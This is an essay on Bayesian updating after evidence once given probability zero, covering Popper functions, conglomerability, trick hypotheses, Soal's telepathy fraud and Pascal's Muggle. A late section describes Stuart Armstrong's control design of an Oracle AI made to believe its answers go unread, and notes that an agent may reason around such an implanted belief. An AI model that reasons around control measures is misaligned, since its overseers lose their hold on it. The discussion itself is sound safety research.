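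Alfréd Rényi's 1955 theory assigns probabilities to sets and allows only certain sets as conditions. If the conditions are all the finite, non-empty sets of whole numbers, a number can be even with probability 1/2 given that it is between 1 and 10, without "even" having any unconditional probability. Statisticians use starting points of this sort, called improper priors, when they want to assume no initial information about a quantity that has no upper limit. Philosophers often mention Rényi and Popper together, but in a 1970 textbook, Rényi's theory has a further axiom under which every permitted condition has positive probability given any larger permitted one. This excludes the cases for which Popper functions are useful.

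Bruno de Finetti and Lester Dubins let the agent condition on every non-empty set, which gives a full conditional probability. Dubins proved in 1975 that any ordinary probability function can be extended to a full one. For infinite sets of possibilities, his proof depends on the axiom of choice, so it does not show how to construct the extension. Easwaran doubts that such functions can describe anybody's credences, for much the same reason that he doubts infinitesimal credences.

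### Conglomerability

A full conditional probability gives one answer for each condition, regardless of the partition the condition comes from. When there are infinitely many possibilities, the resulting credences can fail to be conglomerable. A credence is conglomerable over a partition if it lies between the lowest and highest credences the agent would have after learning which member of the partition is true. This always holds for a finite partition, because the prior credence is an average of the later ones.

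It can fail in a lottery that de Finetti described, which picks a whole number, with every number equally likely. Each number must have probability 0, and the probability of an even number is intuitively 1/2. The numbers can be sorted into groups of three, each with one odd number and two even ones: {1, 0, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {5, 8, 10} and so on. Every number is in exactly one group. If the agent learns which group contains the winner, its credence in an even number should be 2/3, whichever group it is. The agent therefore knows beforehand that learning the group will raise its credence from 1/2 to 2/3.

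An agent like this loses money predictably. Before the news, it considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the winner is even, and it sells one. After the news, it considers 67 cents fair and buys the ticket back, losing 17 cents. The agent also loses expected accuracy, since Easwaran has proved that a plan for updating on a partition maximises expected accuracy only if it is conglomerable over that partition. If conglomerability failed in science, a researcher could design an experiment in which every possible result confirmed the same hypothesis.

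The same thing happens on the sphere to an agent that assigns credence in proportion to arc length on every great circle. It starts with a credence of 1/2 that the point is within 30° of the equator, and it knows that this will fall to 1/3 whichever great circle through the poles it learns the point is on.

One might attribute the failure of conglomerability in de Finetti's lottery to its violation of countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of countably many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Bruce Hill and David Lane showed in 1985 that conglomerability and countable additivity are equivalent on a countable set of possibilities. But countable additivity does not guarantee conglomerability on larger sets, because similar failures appear there for additivity over uncountable collections. Easwaran presents a choice between a conditional probability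 that depends on the partition and one that is sometimes not conglomerable. He prefers Kolmogorov's theory but grants that someone could come to accept any of the losses just described.

This choice does not arise for a draw from a bag of balls, because there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Conglomerability therefore cannot fail, and using primitive conditional probability has no drawback.

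### An ordered list of priors

On a finite set of possibilities, a primitive conditional probability can be written as an ordered list of priors. When evidence arrives, the agent takes the first prior that gives it positive probability and conditions that prior in the usual way. This is called lexicographic probability, after the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel brought it into decision theory in 1991.

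Suppose the agent considers three states of the bag and has two priors.

| | No green balls | Nine white, one green | Ten green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second prior | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent acts on the first prior, which gives probability 0 to the bag containing any green balls. If the agent learns that the bag contains at least one, it turns to the second prior, which gives this evidence probability 1. The agent's new credences are then 0.9 and 0.1, and a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is white is worth 0.9 × 90 cents, or 81 cents.

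If the agent instead draws a green ball, which had probability zero under the first prior, it applies Bayes' rule to the second prior. The draw had probability 0.1 from the bag with one green ball and 1 from the all-green bag, so the two states get weights of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives credences of about 0.47 for the bag with one green ball and 0.53 for the all-green bag.

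In the theory of Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, the later priors also affect choices before any surprise. The agent compares acts by their expected utility under the first prior and uses the second prior to break ties. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the bag contains a green ball. Keeping the ticket and giving it away both have an expected value of $0 under the first prior, but giving it away costs $1 under the second, so the agent keeps it. Defenders of strict coherence wanted this behaviour, and the agent achieves it with a credence of 0 in green balls.

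John Kemeny proved in 1955 that for a language with finitely many basic sentences, Popper functions and ordered lists are equivalent if no state has positive probability in more than one prior on the list. A single prior that gives the three states probabilities 1 − ε, 0.9ε and 0.1ε, where ε is infinitesimal, also yields the same beliefs if the agent rounds its posteriors to the nearest real number.

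With infinitely many states, Popper functions and ordered lists of priors are not always equivalent. Joseph Halpern gives an example, which he credits to Robert Stalnaker, in which any two states are equally likely given that one of them obtains. A Popper function can represent this, but an ordered list cannot. The list would have to give each pair of states equal positive probabilities in the same prior. Infinitely many states would then have the same positive probability in one prior, and their probabilities would sum to more than 1.

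### Whether a different formalism helps

Some philosophers see the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox as a fault of Kolmogorov's theory and a reason to prefer Popper's. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, argue that changing the theory does not help. They imagine two projectiles that rebound from obstacles at independent speeds X and Y, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre per second, and ask how probable it is that X is more than half a metre per second, given that the speeds are equal.

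One way to find out is to suppose that the speeds are nearly equal and then let the gap shrink. If "nearly equal" means that the difference X − Y is close to 0, the answer is 1/2. If it means that the ratio X/Y is close to 1, the answer is 3/4. A gap of a given size changes the ratio less when both speeds are high, so each speed gets a weight proportional to the speed itself. Using ratios is also reasonable, because people who measured speed on a logarithmic scale would see them as differences.

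Appeals to independence also fail. Since the speeds X and Y are independent and uniform, learning that they are equal seems to tell the agent nothing about X, and for quantities with finitely many values this is a theorem. But the kinetic energies of two projectiles of equal mass are independent and not uniform, and for finitely many values it is also a theorem that learning two such quantities are equal tells the agent something about each. The energies are equal exactly when the speeds are, so the two principles conflict.

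A Popper function gives a single answer to the question about the projectiles. But Meehan and Zhang note that for each answer reached by shrinking a gap, some Popper function gives that answer and fits the whole description of the case. Using infinitesimals leaves the choice of answer just as open. Meehan and Zhang conclude that the description does not determine the physical probability, and that scientists who rely on one answer are drawing on further physical facts. For credences, they also leave open the possibility that an agent may reasonably respond differently to two descriptions of the same event.

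The probability conditional on an event of probability zero depends on the choice of a partition in Kolmogorov's theory and on the choice of a conditional probability function in Popper's. Neither theory contains a reason to choose one partition or function over another.

### Earman's objections

Earman makes this point against every proposed repair. He imagines an agent that has just verified something it had given credence 0 and that wants to remain a good Bayesian, and he considers the advice it might receive.

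The agent could start again with regular credences, using infinitesimals if necessary. One objection is that it would lose regularity with its first piece of evidence. Earman also doubts that regularity is a good ideal. Quantum mechanics gives some outcomes a chance of exactly 0, and an agent who knows the chances should presumably match its credences to them. The agent could restore regularity after each update by returning a little credence to everything it has just excluded, but there are many ways to do this and it has no basis for choosing between them.

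Earman thinks full conditional probabilities have the same two defects. Once the agent has learned F, it has no usable credences given conditions incompatible with F, so its conditional probability is no longer full. It could adopt a new one, but many are available, and he considers "choose some full conditional probability" empty advice.

The complaint about instability seems overstated. Suppose the agent with two priors learns that the bag has at least one green ball, and then that all ten are green. Its original conditional probability covers this, because the two pieces of evidence can be true together. The agent has a problem only if it then learns that the bag has no green balls. Some of its evidence must then be false, and it has to decide what to give up, which conditioning was never meant to do. The complaint that the choice of second prior is arbitrary is much harder to answer,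 because the axioms give no reason to prefer 0.9 and 0.1 over 0.1 and 0.9.

Earman also considers evidence that changes an agent's credences over a partition without making the agent sure of any member. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. The new credence in H is the sum, over the members F, of P(H given F) × the new credence in F. If a glimpse into the bag in poor light raises the agent's credence in "at least one green ball" from 0 to 0.7, applying the rule requires probabilities given that there is a green ball, which the ratio formula does not supply. Omitting that term would make the agent's credences add up to 0.3.

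An agent can combine Jeffrey's rule with a full conditional probability, which Earman calls an unholy marriage. With the second prior above, the credences after the glimpse are 0.3 for no green balls, 0.63 for one green ball and 0.07 for ten. This works for one glimpse, but before a second the agent needs a full conditional probability that fits its new credences, and again there may be many.

Jeffrey's rule could also help the agent avoid the problem. If the agent starts with regular credences and never becomes certain of anything, the rule keeps all its credences above 0. Earman pictures this agent making its observations by "dim, flickering candle light". He thinks it is a virtue to allow for uncertain learning, but that requiring all learning to be uncertain is self-serving. A defender could say that all observation is uncertain. Earman replies that this needs an argument, though one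 does not seem hard to give, since anyone can misjudge the colour of a ball. But avoiding certainty only protects credences that were already positive, so it does not help with a bag that the agent never thought of.

His other general complaint is that nobody has worked out infinitesimal or full conditional probabilities for quantum mechanics, where events do not combine as they do in ordinary probability theory. Yet his one successful example comes from quantum mechanics. A physicist named Oscar tests whether a system is in a particular pure state, which is a complete specification of the system. The result is "yes", to which he had given a credence of 0. If the system has more than two dimensions, a theorem of Andrew Gleason's implies that only one countably additive set of credences is compatible with being certain of that result, so Oscar's new credences are fixed whatever he believed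 before. The counterpart for the bag is learning that all ten balls are green, which leaves only one possible state. Learning that there is at least one green ball leaves two, and the agent needs some other basis for dividing credence between them.

Earman asks Bayesians to extend the agent's new credences to everything else it has opinions about, and then either prove that only one extension is possible or justify the one they chose. He mentions some strategies without endorsing any. Bayesians could look for further principles of rationality, such as changing beliefs as little as possible. They could settle for solutions that suit particular problems, or let each agent revise as it likes, just as many of them let it choose its first prior.

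This last option is consistent, but under it we can no longer expect agents who start with different opinions to agree as evidence accumulates. Two agents could both be certain that the bag has no green balls and agree on every bet they are offered about the next draw, while one has a second prior of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. If they then learn that the bag has a green ball, the first will value the ticket on white at 81 cents and the second at 9 cents, even though both have followed the rules.

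## Explaining impossible evidence by trickery, error or illusion

People who see something they had thought impossible usually suspect a trick or a mistake, for example that somebody swapped the balls or that they misread the colour in poor light. They seldom switch to a second prior. A trick hypothesis attributes surprising evidence to deception, error, illusion or a hidden mechanism. The competing hypothesis, that the surprising thing really happened, is called the marvel.

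If the agent gave both the trick and the marvel nonzero credence beforehand, the odds between them after data D are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. When D is equally probable under both hypotheses, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. More data of the same sort won't change them either, so an agent who thought a trick 10,000 times as probable as the marvel will still think so after a thousand demonstrations.

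The trick and the marvel both gain probability at the expense of the ordinary hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives the marvel a prior of 1 in 10 billion and the trick a prior of 1 in a million, and divides the rest among hypotheses that exclude D. Once the agent observes D, those hypotheses drop to 0, the trick rises to 0.9999 and the marvel rises to 0.0001. The marvel is now a million times as probable as before, but repeating the demonstration will not raise it further. If the marvel's prior had been 0, the trick's probability would have risen to 1.

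Trickery can become more probable than hypotheses that exclude the data even if it predicts the data poorly, because it only has to give the data positive probability. A small suspicion of trickery can also grow quickly against hypotheses that merely make the data rare. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives an example about text messages. A relative asks for money with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, while an acquaintance asks with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both requests are twice as likely from someone in need, so an agent who fully trusted the messages would learn the same thing from each. But a scammer can pose as either person and always asks for money.

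Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.01 that a message is from a scammer and 0.5 that the supposed sender is in need. A request in the relative's name is then a scam with probability 0.02, and one in the acquaintance's name is a scam with probability 0.985. The agent's credence that the relative needs money rises from 0.5 to 0.66, while its credence that the acquaintance does rises only to 0.502. Both updates follow Bayes' rule. The low probability of the message matters because it affects how much the agent trusts the source.

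### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability (Jaynes 2003). Jaynes analyses an experiment that the mathematician Samuel Soal and his colleague Frederick Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Chance alone would make her right a fifth of the time, giving about 7,420 hits in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 hits, a rate of 25.36%, which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

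If each guess is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of exactly r hits in n trials is

P(r hits given q) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] × q^r × (1 − q)^(n − r)

The reported score has a probability of about 3 × 10^−139 if q = 0.2, and about 0.005 if q = 0.2536, the telepathic hypothesis that fits best. The second probability is no higher because many neighbouring scores are almost as likely. The likelihood ratio therefore favours telepathy over chance by more than 10^136 to 1. Someone who considers only these two hypotheses, and whose prior for telepathy is not tiny, will end up with a credence in telepathy that starts with over a hundred nines after the decimal point.

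Jaynes regards this as a naive use of probability theory, because other hypotheses would also account for the report. Somebody may have made clerical errors. Mrs Stewart may have been amusing herself with a small mirror, the experimenters may have left out her bad days, or one of them may have made up the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and reckons that there may be a hundred of them worth considering. He assumes that deception could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could. Chance then drops out of the calculation, leaving

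P(telepathy given D) ≈ P(telepathy) / [P(telepathy) + P(deception)]

where P(deception) is the total prior for all the deception hypotheses. Telepathy can come close to certainty only if its prior is much larger than this total. Jaynes thought that every one of the deception hypotheses was more probable than telepathy, so no score could convince him.

His own prior for telepathy was about 1 in 10 billion. He arrived at it by a method of the statistician I. J. Good, imagining that chance and telepathy are the only possibilities and then considering how much evidence would make telepathy credible. Combined with a prior of 1 in a million for deception, this gives the 0.0001 calculated earlier.

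In the same book's discussion of multiple hypotheses, Jaynes describes a similar effect as the resurrection of a dead hypothesis. An inspector thinks that a batch of parts is either good, with one part in six defective, or bad, with one in three defective, and gives odds of 10 to 1 that it is good. The inspector also gives a prior probability of one in a million to a breakdown that makes 99% of the parts defective. If the first five parts are all defective, the probability of a breakdown is only about 0.002, and the inspector can ignore it without noticeable error. The probability rises to 0.37 after ten defective parts in a row, and to above 0.99 after fifteen. Mrs Stewart's score resurrects telepathy and deception together, and cannot change the odds between them.

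A more spectacular report can make people more confident that something is wrong with it. Jaynes found the same observation in Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in the early nineteenth century that people who tell of miracles weaken the belief they hope to create. Jaynes also admitted that his calculation was too simple, because it treated the trials as independent. After a few hundred trials with too many hits, a sensible observer would suspect some lasting cause and expect the excess to continue. Allowing for this would change the numbers but not his conclusion.

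### The evidence of fraud

Jaynes's argument does not require anyone to have cheated, but Soal almost certainly did. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, an article by the psychical researcher Donald West, calls his fraud the most serious in parapsychology. Soal had been an unlikely suspect because he had spent years testing people without success, had published a huge report of chance results in 1932, and had attacked other researchers for lax methods. In 1940 he announced that Mrs Stewart and another subject, Basil Shackleton, had scored above chance on the card before or after the intended one.

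The Shackleton sessions had screens, witnesses and a second experimenter, and copies of the score sheets went to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. These precautions made it hard for Shackleton to cheat but did much less to stop Soal, who prepared the sequence of target cards himself.

In 1960 it emerged that Gretl Albert, who had looked at the cards in one session, had said she saw Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. A statistical analysis in 1974 found the pattern that such changes would leave. According to The Skeptic's *From the archive*, the pattern appeared in only three of 40 sittings, including the one Albert had described, but it could explain all the apparent telepathy in those three. Nearly every parapsychologist who commented still rejected the charge of fraud. That could be rational for someone with a high prior for telepathy and great trust in Soal, since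 the other 37 sittings were still unexplained.

It became much harder to defend in 1978, when Betty Markwick studied the copies that Broad had received. She found that the supposedly random target sequences repeated earlier ones for up to 25 digits. Occasionally a repeated sequence had an extra digit inserted, and Shackleton had almost always guessed that digit correctly. Honest telepathy gives no reason for the hits to fall on those digits, but one would expect them to if Soal had left gaps and filled them in after seeing the guesses.

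West and Markwick examined Mrs Stewart's records in 2000. Most of the score sheets and nearly all of the guess sheets were later copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the few original score sheets, some of the digits that produced hits differed from the others in ink or alignment. Markwick suggests that Soal left some target digits faint or easy to alter and substituted guess sheets that he had filled in to match them. West counts just over 33,000 guesses under the usual conditions, compared with the 37,100 in Jaynes. He concludes that none of Soal's work with Mrs Stewart can be trusted and that she was a victim of the fraud. The true explanation was therefore on Jaynes's list, but it did not involve the mirror.

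### Evidence that separates a trick from a marvel

Evidence changes the odds between a trick and a marvel only when it is more probable under one than under the other. The inserted digits that Markwick found favoured a trick because they were more probable under it. Evidence for a marvel has to come from a test that a trick would probably fail.

Suppose a trick is initially 10,000 times as probable as the marvel. Independent teams then repeat the experiment. Each team would certainly get a positive result if the marvel were real, but would get one only a tenth of the time if it were a trick. After four positive results the odds are even, and after six they favour the marvel by 100 to 1. This calculation assumes the teams are independent. If one trickster could tamper with all their records, six positive results might count for little more than one.

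Gaither Pratt, in the United States, was the only other experimenter to test Mrs Stewart, and she scored at chance. This is weaker evidence against her than it may look, because a believer could also have expected it. Soal had already reported that her ability was fading, and Psi Encyclopedia notes that Pratt tested her long afterwards.

Jaynes also gives two examples in which the marvel was real. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and other French scientists could study. The second example is Jaynes's own work with G. Larry Bretthorst on extracting frequencies from signals, such as those of nuclear magnetic resonance. Jaynes thought a claimed improvement of 50% would have convinced people at once. But their method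 was better by several orders of magnitude, and colleagues at first found it easier to believe the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst therefore gave away their programs so that doubters could run them on any data they liked. This worked because doubters who chose the data themselves could rule out most ways of rigging the result.

### Confidence in a model

A calculation can also be wrong without any deception. Scott Alexander, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. It would be a mistake to adopt that number as one's own credence, because people make errors in statistics and programming far more often than one time in a billion. The probability of an upset U is

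P(U) = P(model sound) × P(U given model sound) + P(model flawed) × P(U given model flawed)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the incumbent has a 50% chance of losing. The overall probability that the incumbent loses is then about 1 in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the incumbent does lose, the agent should be almost certain that the model was flawed.

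Alexander argues that a flaw in the model should move the agent back toward 50–50, even though the flaw might have made the model too cautious, so that the real chance of an upset is one in a trillion. The agent needed strong evidence to move away from 50–50, and a flaw weakens whatever evidence the model supplied. This reasoning does not apply to a fair-looking lottery with a billion tickets. Someone may have rigged it, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's chance remains one in a billion.

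Alexander's other examples are real arguments. During a debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, one commenter suggested a chance of 1 in 10^25, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for ages without harm. But black holes made by cosmic rays might fly through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might not. Physicists later answered this objection with evidence from white dwarf stars. Alexander says that if one is 99% sure an argument is sound, it can reduce the probability of disaster only by a factor of about a hundred, however small a probability the argument gives. He also quotes a creationist who put the odds that God created the living cell at 10^4,478,296 to 1.

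Mrs Stewart's score is a smaller example. The usual bell-curve approximation would have overstated the evidence against chance by a factor of more than 100 million, because it is unreliable so far from the average.

Model error is one reason why zero-probability evidence may be less common than it seems. Even if a model gives an observation probability 0, the agent's overall credence in that observation is positive if the agent gives positive probability both to the model being flawed and to the observation given that it is flawed. The ratio formula then works, and the observation raises the agent's credence that the model is flawed to 1. The agent must still assign probabilities to various observations given that the model is flawed, which is the difficulty it had with the catch-all hypothesis.

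### Hypotheses that can explain anything

If trickery can explain any result, it seems to predict nothing, so perhaps it should not be allowed as an explanation. Bourke reports that Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of science, considered accusations of fraud in parapsychology unscientific for the same sorts of reasons people gave for dismissing parapsychology itself.

The mathematics already contains part of this objection. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the possible results must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that allows every result must give most of them a very low probability. Mrs Stewart could have had any number of hits from 0 to 37,100. A trick that made all of these equally likely would give her actual score a probability of 1/37,101, or about 0.000027. Telepathy with a hit rate of exactly 25.36% gives it a probability of 0.005, about 177 times as much.

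However, the figure of 25.36% came from the data. If telepathy were equally likely to produce any hit rate from 0 to 1, it would also give every score a probability of 1/37,101, and the likelihood ratio would be 1 again. A telepath who announced the rate of 25.36% in advance would have a much stronger case for the factor of 177, unless a trickster heard the announcement. Even that factor would not overcome prior odds of 10,000 to 1. Chance explains the score far worse than either trickery or telepathy, so it remains a poor explanation even though the trick hypothesis is vague.

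The objection applies to an agent who invents the details of the trick after each result and then treats the result as if the trick had predicted it. An agent who first suspects a mirror, then suspects forged records once a screen rules out the mirror, must use the prior it already had for forged records, which may still be large enough. A specific accusation can also be tested. Albert's account implied that too many 4s and 5s would coincide with hits in the session she attended, and the analysts found this excess.

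### An agent that cannot believe in an assassination

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes what happens when an agent can never accept the true explanation. His agent gives prior probability 0 to the hypothesis that anyone assassinated President John F. Kennedy. This is a zero-prior hypothesis, like the bag of nine white balls. The evidence for it has a positive probability, because someone could have faked that evidence, so the agent can still use the ratio formula.

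At first the agent behaves strangely. If it had been in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home because it was certain he was in no danger. After the shooting it disbelieves the reports and concludes that the films are fakes, the witnesses are deluded, and the body belongs to an actor or a twin. It also takes the usual conspiracy theories to be part of the cover-up, since they all agree that someone killed the president.

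But the agent fails every time it tries to expose the conspiracy, so it concludes that the conspirators are extremely thorough and stops expecting any of them to confess. It therefore comes to predict, as an ordinary person would, that the next document or witness will probably also indicate that the assassination happened.

Armstrong thinks that if the agent investigates for long enough, it may abandon the conspiracy explanation. It may decide instead that Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and that the president's head exploded at that moment from unrelated natural causes. This is extremely improbable, but it may eventually be the best explanation left. Having accepted one miracle, the agent looks for others and finds none. It concludes that the miracle was unrepeatable and left no physical trace, and its expectations about the future become almost the same as everyone else's.

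If a conspiracy was certain never to leave a trace, the evidence would be as probable under it as under the miracle, so by the rule for odds no amount of evidence would change the odds between them. The miracle can therefore end up more probable than the conspiracies only if each conspiracy either had some chance of being exposed or was less probable than the miracle to begin with.

Suppose, for example, that the agent starts with a credence of 0.999 in a sloppy hoax, about 0.001 in a careful hoax, and one in a billion in the miracle. Each new piece of evidence fits an assassination with probability 0.5 if the hoax is sloppy, 0.99 if it is careful, and 1 if the miracle happened.

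| Pieces of evidence that fit an assassination | Sloppy hoax | Careful hoax | Miracle | Probability that the next piece fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | ≈ 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | ≈ 0 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.999 | ≈ 0 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | ≈ 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.990 |
| 1,500 | ≈ 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| 2,000 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.99998 |

The agent's credence in the assassination is 0 in every row, but by the last row its predictions are nearly perfect. They improve because the agent had some credence in a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the truth. The agent with two possible bags had no such hypothesis, so it went on giving white a probability of only 1/2 however many white balls it drew. It could have learned to predict the draws if it had allowed for someone secretly swapping balls to imitate a bag of nine white balls and one green.

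### When the difference affects what the agent does

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if, whatever the agent does, they give the same probability to every observation it could make from now on. If the agent cares only about those observations, each act has the same expected utility under both hypotheses. Its choices then don't depend on whether it believes that the impossible event happened or that everything looks as if it happened.

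The equivalence holds only after the agents have seen the evidence. On the morning of the shooting, the two kinds of agent disagree about whether to guard the president, and he could die as a result.

Predictions that are close but not identical can also lead to different acts when the stakes are high. Suppose that each further search for proof of the hoax costs $1 million, and that finding proof would be worth $1 billion. An ordinary agent who is sure of the assassination will not search. After 1,000 pieces of evidence, Armstrong's agent predicts the next one almost as well as the ordinary agent does, with a probability of 0.990 that it will fit. But it still gives about a 1% chance to exposing the hoax, so another search is worth nearly $10 million to it and it keeps searching. After 1,500 pieces, a search is worth about $2 million, which is still more than it costs. After 2,000, a search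 is worth less than $20,000, so the agent stops.

The agent may also care about something it will never observe. In the miracle story, Oswald is guilty of attempted murder but not of murder. A judge who wanted to punish only actual murderers would treat him differently in the two stories, even if no future evidence could tell them apart. If a bookmaker pays according to the official verdict, Armstrong's agent will bet that Kennedy's death was an assassination, as anyone else would. But the agent would regard the same ticket as worthless if payment depended on the truth as revealed by an infallible judge.

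Believing in a miracle can also affect how an agent protects other presidents. An ordinary agent learns from the shooting in Dallas that a gunman with a rifle can kill a president in a moving car, while the agent that believes in a miracle learns only that a gunman can get close enough to shoot. If it used this one case to decide how much to spend on future protection, it might spend too little. If it had many other assassinations to learn from, the difference would be small.

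### Making an AI system believe something impossible

Armstrong is interested in such agents because of his work on controlling artificial ones, which often involves changing an agent's probabilities or goals so that it acts as if it believed something impossible. One of his designs is an Oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The designers make the Oracle believe that nobody will read its answer, so that it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

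The Kennedy example is a warning against trying to control an agent forever with one false belief, because the agent may work around the belief until it behaves like any other agent. But the example also suggests that an agent can hold a false belief without becoming deluded about everything else, which is what the Oracle's designers want.

In particular, they want the belief not to change the Oracle's view of the past. If X represents whether anyone reads the message, and B is any earlier event, then P(B given X) should be close to P(B). Later events can depend on X to any degree. An Oracle that explained its lack of readers by supposing that its operators had all died would fail this test, and its answers might be useless.

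Armstrong's solution is to build in what he calls a scrambling point, such as a very noisy wire that carries the message or a quantum event that determines whether it gets through. The Oracle can then attribute the lack of a reader to chance at that point, without revising its beliefs about earlier events. In the Kennedy story, the miracle is the scrambling point and connects two different pasts to the same future, whereas the Oracle's scrambling point has to connect a single past to two different futures.

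This would fail if the Oracle could predict the noise, since it would then have to suppose that something in the past was different. The requirement is also stricter than in the Kennedy case. Armstrong expects the assassination denier to find its miracle eventually, as long as the world is complex and random enough, but the Oracle's designers need the scrambling to work for every realistic past.

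When somebody does read the message, the Oracle, like the denier, faces evidence for something it cannot believe. The designers can reset it. An agent that has to keep running would first have to work through the hoax and miracle explanations, and might do a lot of damage before its behaviour returned to normal.

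## Slow updating, rapid updating and replacing the prior

Armstrong's agent needed more than a thousand pieces of evidence before it could predict events about as well as an ordinary person, and it never came to believe in the assassination. Under Bayes' rule, how fast an agent changes its mind depends on the hypothesis's prior probability and on how strongly each observation favours the hypothesis.

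The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio becomes adding its logarithm. In base 10, a prior of one in a million has log-odds of about −6, and even odds are 0. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 1, so six such observations bring that prior to even odds, and a prior of 10^−12 needs twelve. A prior of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so no number of such observations can raise it.

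| Observations with likelihood ratio 10 | Prior of 10^−6 | Prior of 10^−12 | Prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 10^−12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10^−9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 10^−7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0 |

A hypothesis that starts a million times less probable needs only six more observations. The table also shows why ordinary updating can look like a sudden conversion. The log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, but the probability stays near zero for a while and then goes from 0.09 to 0.91 in two observations.

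Small priors don't always call for a long investigation either. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) points out that anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results comes to believe in a sequence whose prior probability was less than one in a million. A glance at the written record is enough, because that record would be very unlikely if the tosses had come out any other way. By contrast, a trick could also have produced Mrs Stewart's score.

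### Low priors and resilient ones

A credence, whether high or low, is resilient if it moves little in response to each observation. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, gives the extreme case of an agent who is certain that a coin is fair. After 100 heads in a row, an agent with this prior who follows Bayes' rule still assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the next toss.

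Two other agents also begin at 1/2. One acts as if it had already seen 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, and uses the running frequency of heads as its credence. The other is nearly sure that the coin is fair but assigns a probability of one in a million to the coin having two heads.

| Heads in a row | Certain the coin is fair | Imagined record of 1,000 tosses | One in a million for two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
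| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.545 | ≈ 1 |

The agent with the tiny prior learns fastest because it has a definite hypothesis, that the coin has two heads, whose odds double with every toss that lands heads. The agent with the imagined record has a moderate credence that is hard to shift. This may be sensible if it has seen 1,000 tosses of that coin, but stubborn otherwise. So asking whether an agent's prior was too low may miss the fault. Resilience depends on what the agent would believe after each observation, and its credence about the next toss doesn't show that.

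### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's essay is about priors so small that no evidence could raise them to an ordinary level. It begins with a puzzle he named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save an enormous number of lives for $5. Suppose the number is a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. An agent that multiplies probabilities by lives will pay unless it thinks the probability that the offer is genuine is around one in a googolplex or less.

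Penalising complicated hypotheses does not lower the probability that far. Under a common rule, a hypothesis that takes n bits to describe gets a prior of about 2^−n. If the stranger offered to save only 10^100 lives, one could reply that the story takes more than 332 bits to describe, which puts its prior below 10^−100. But "a googolplex" briefly describes a far bigger number, and the stakes can keep growing much faster than the length of the story. The agent's expected utilities may then fail to converge.

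The economist Robin Hanson suggested a further penalty. Few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so someone with no other information about their position should assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It justifies refusing the stranger, but it also has a drawback.

The stranger now tears open the sky, and a giant image of him appears, ready to press the button. The agent still refuses. It would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex to 1, and the chance that its neurons misfired and produced the whole scene is greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky's generous upper limit on the likelihood ratio that a century of experience could supply is a 1 followed by 10^26 zeros, which is far below a googolplex. The same agent would have to reject a simple physical theory that fits every telescope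 reading if the theory implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people. This agent, called Pascal's Muggle, has a positive prior that is effectively zero.

The penalty is harmless at smaller scales. If the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and about 10^11 humans have influenced whether that happens, the prior for being one of those humans is around 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room supplies far more.

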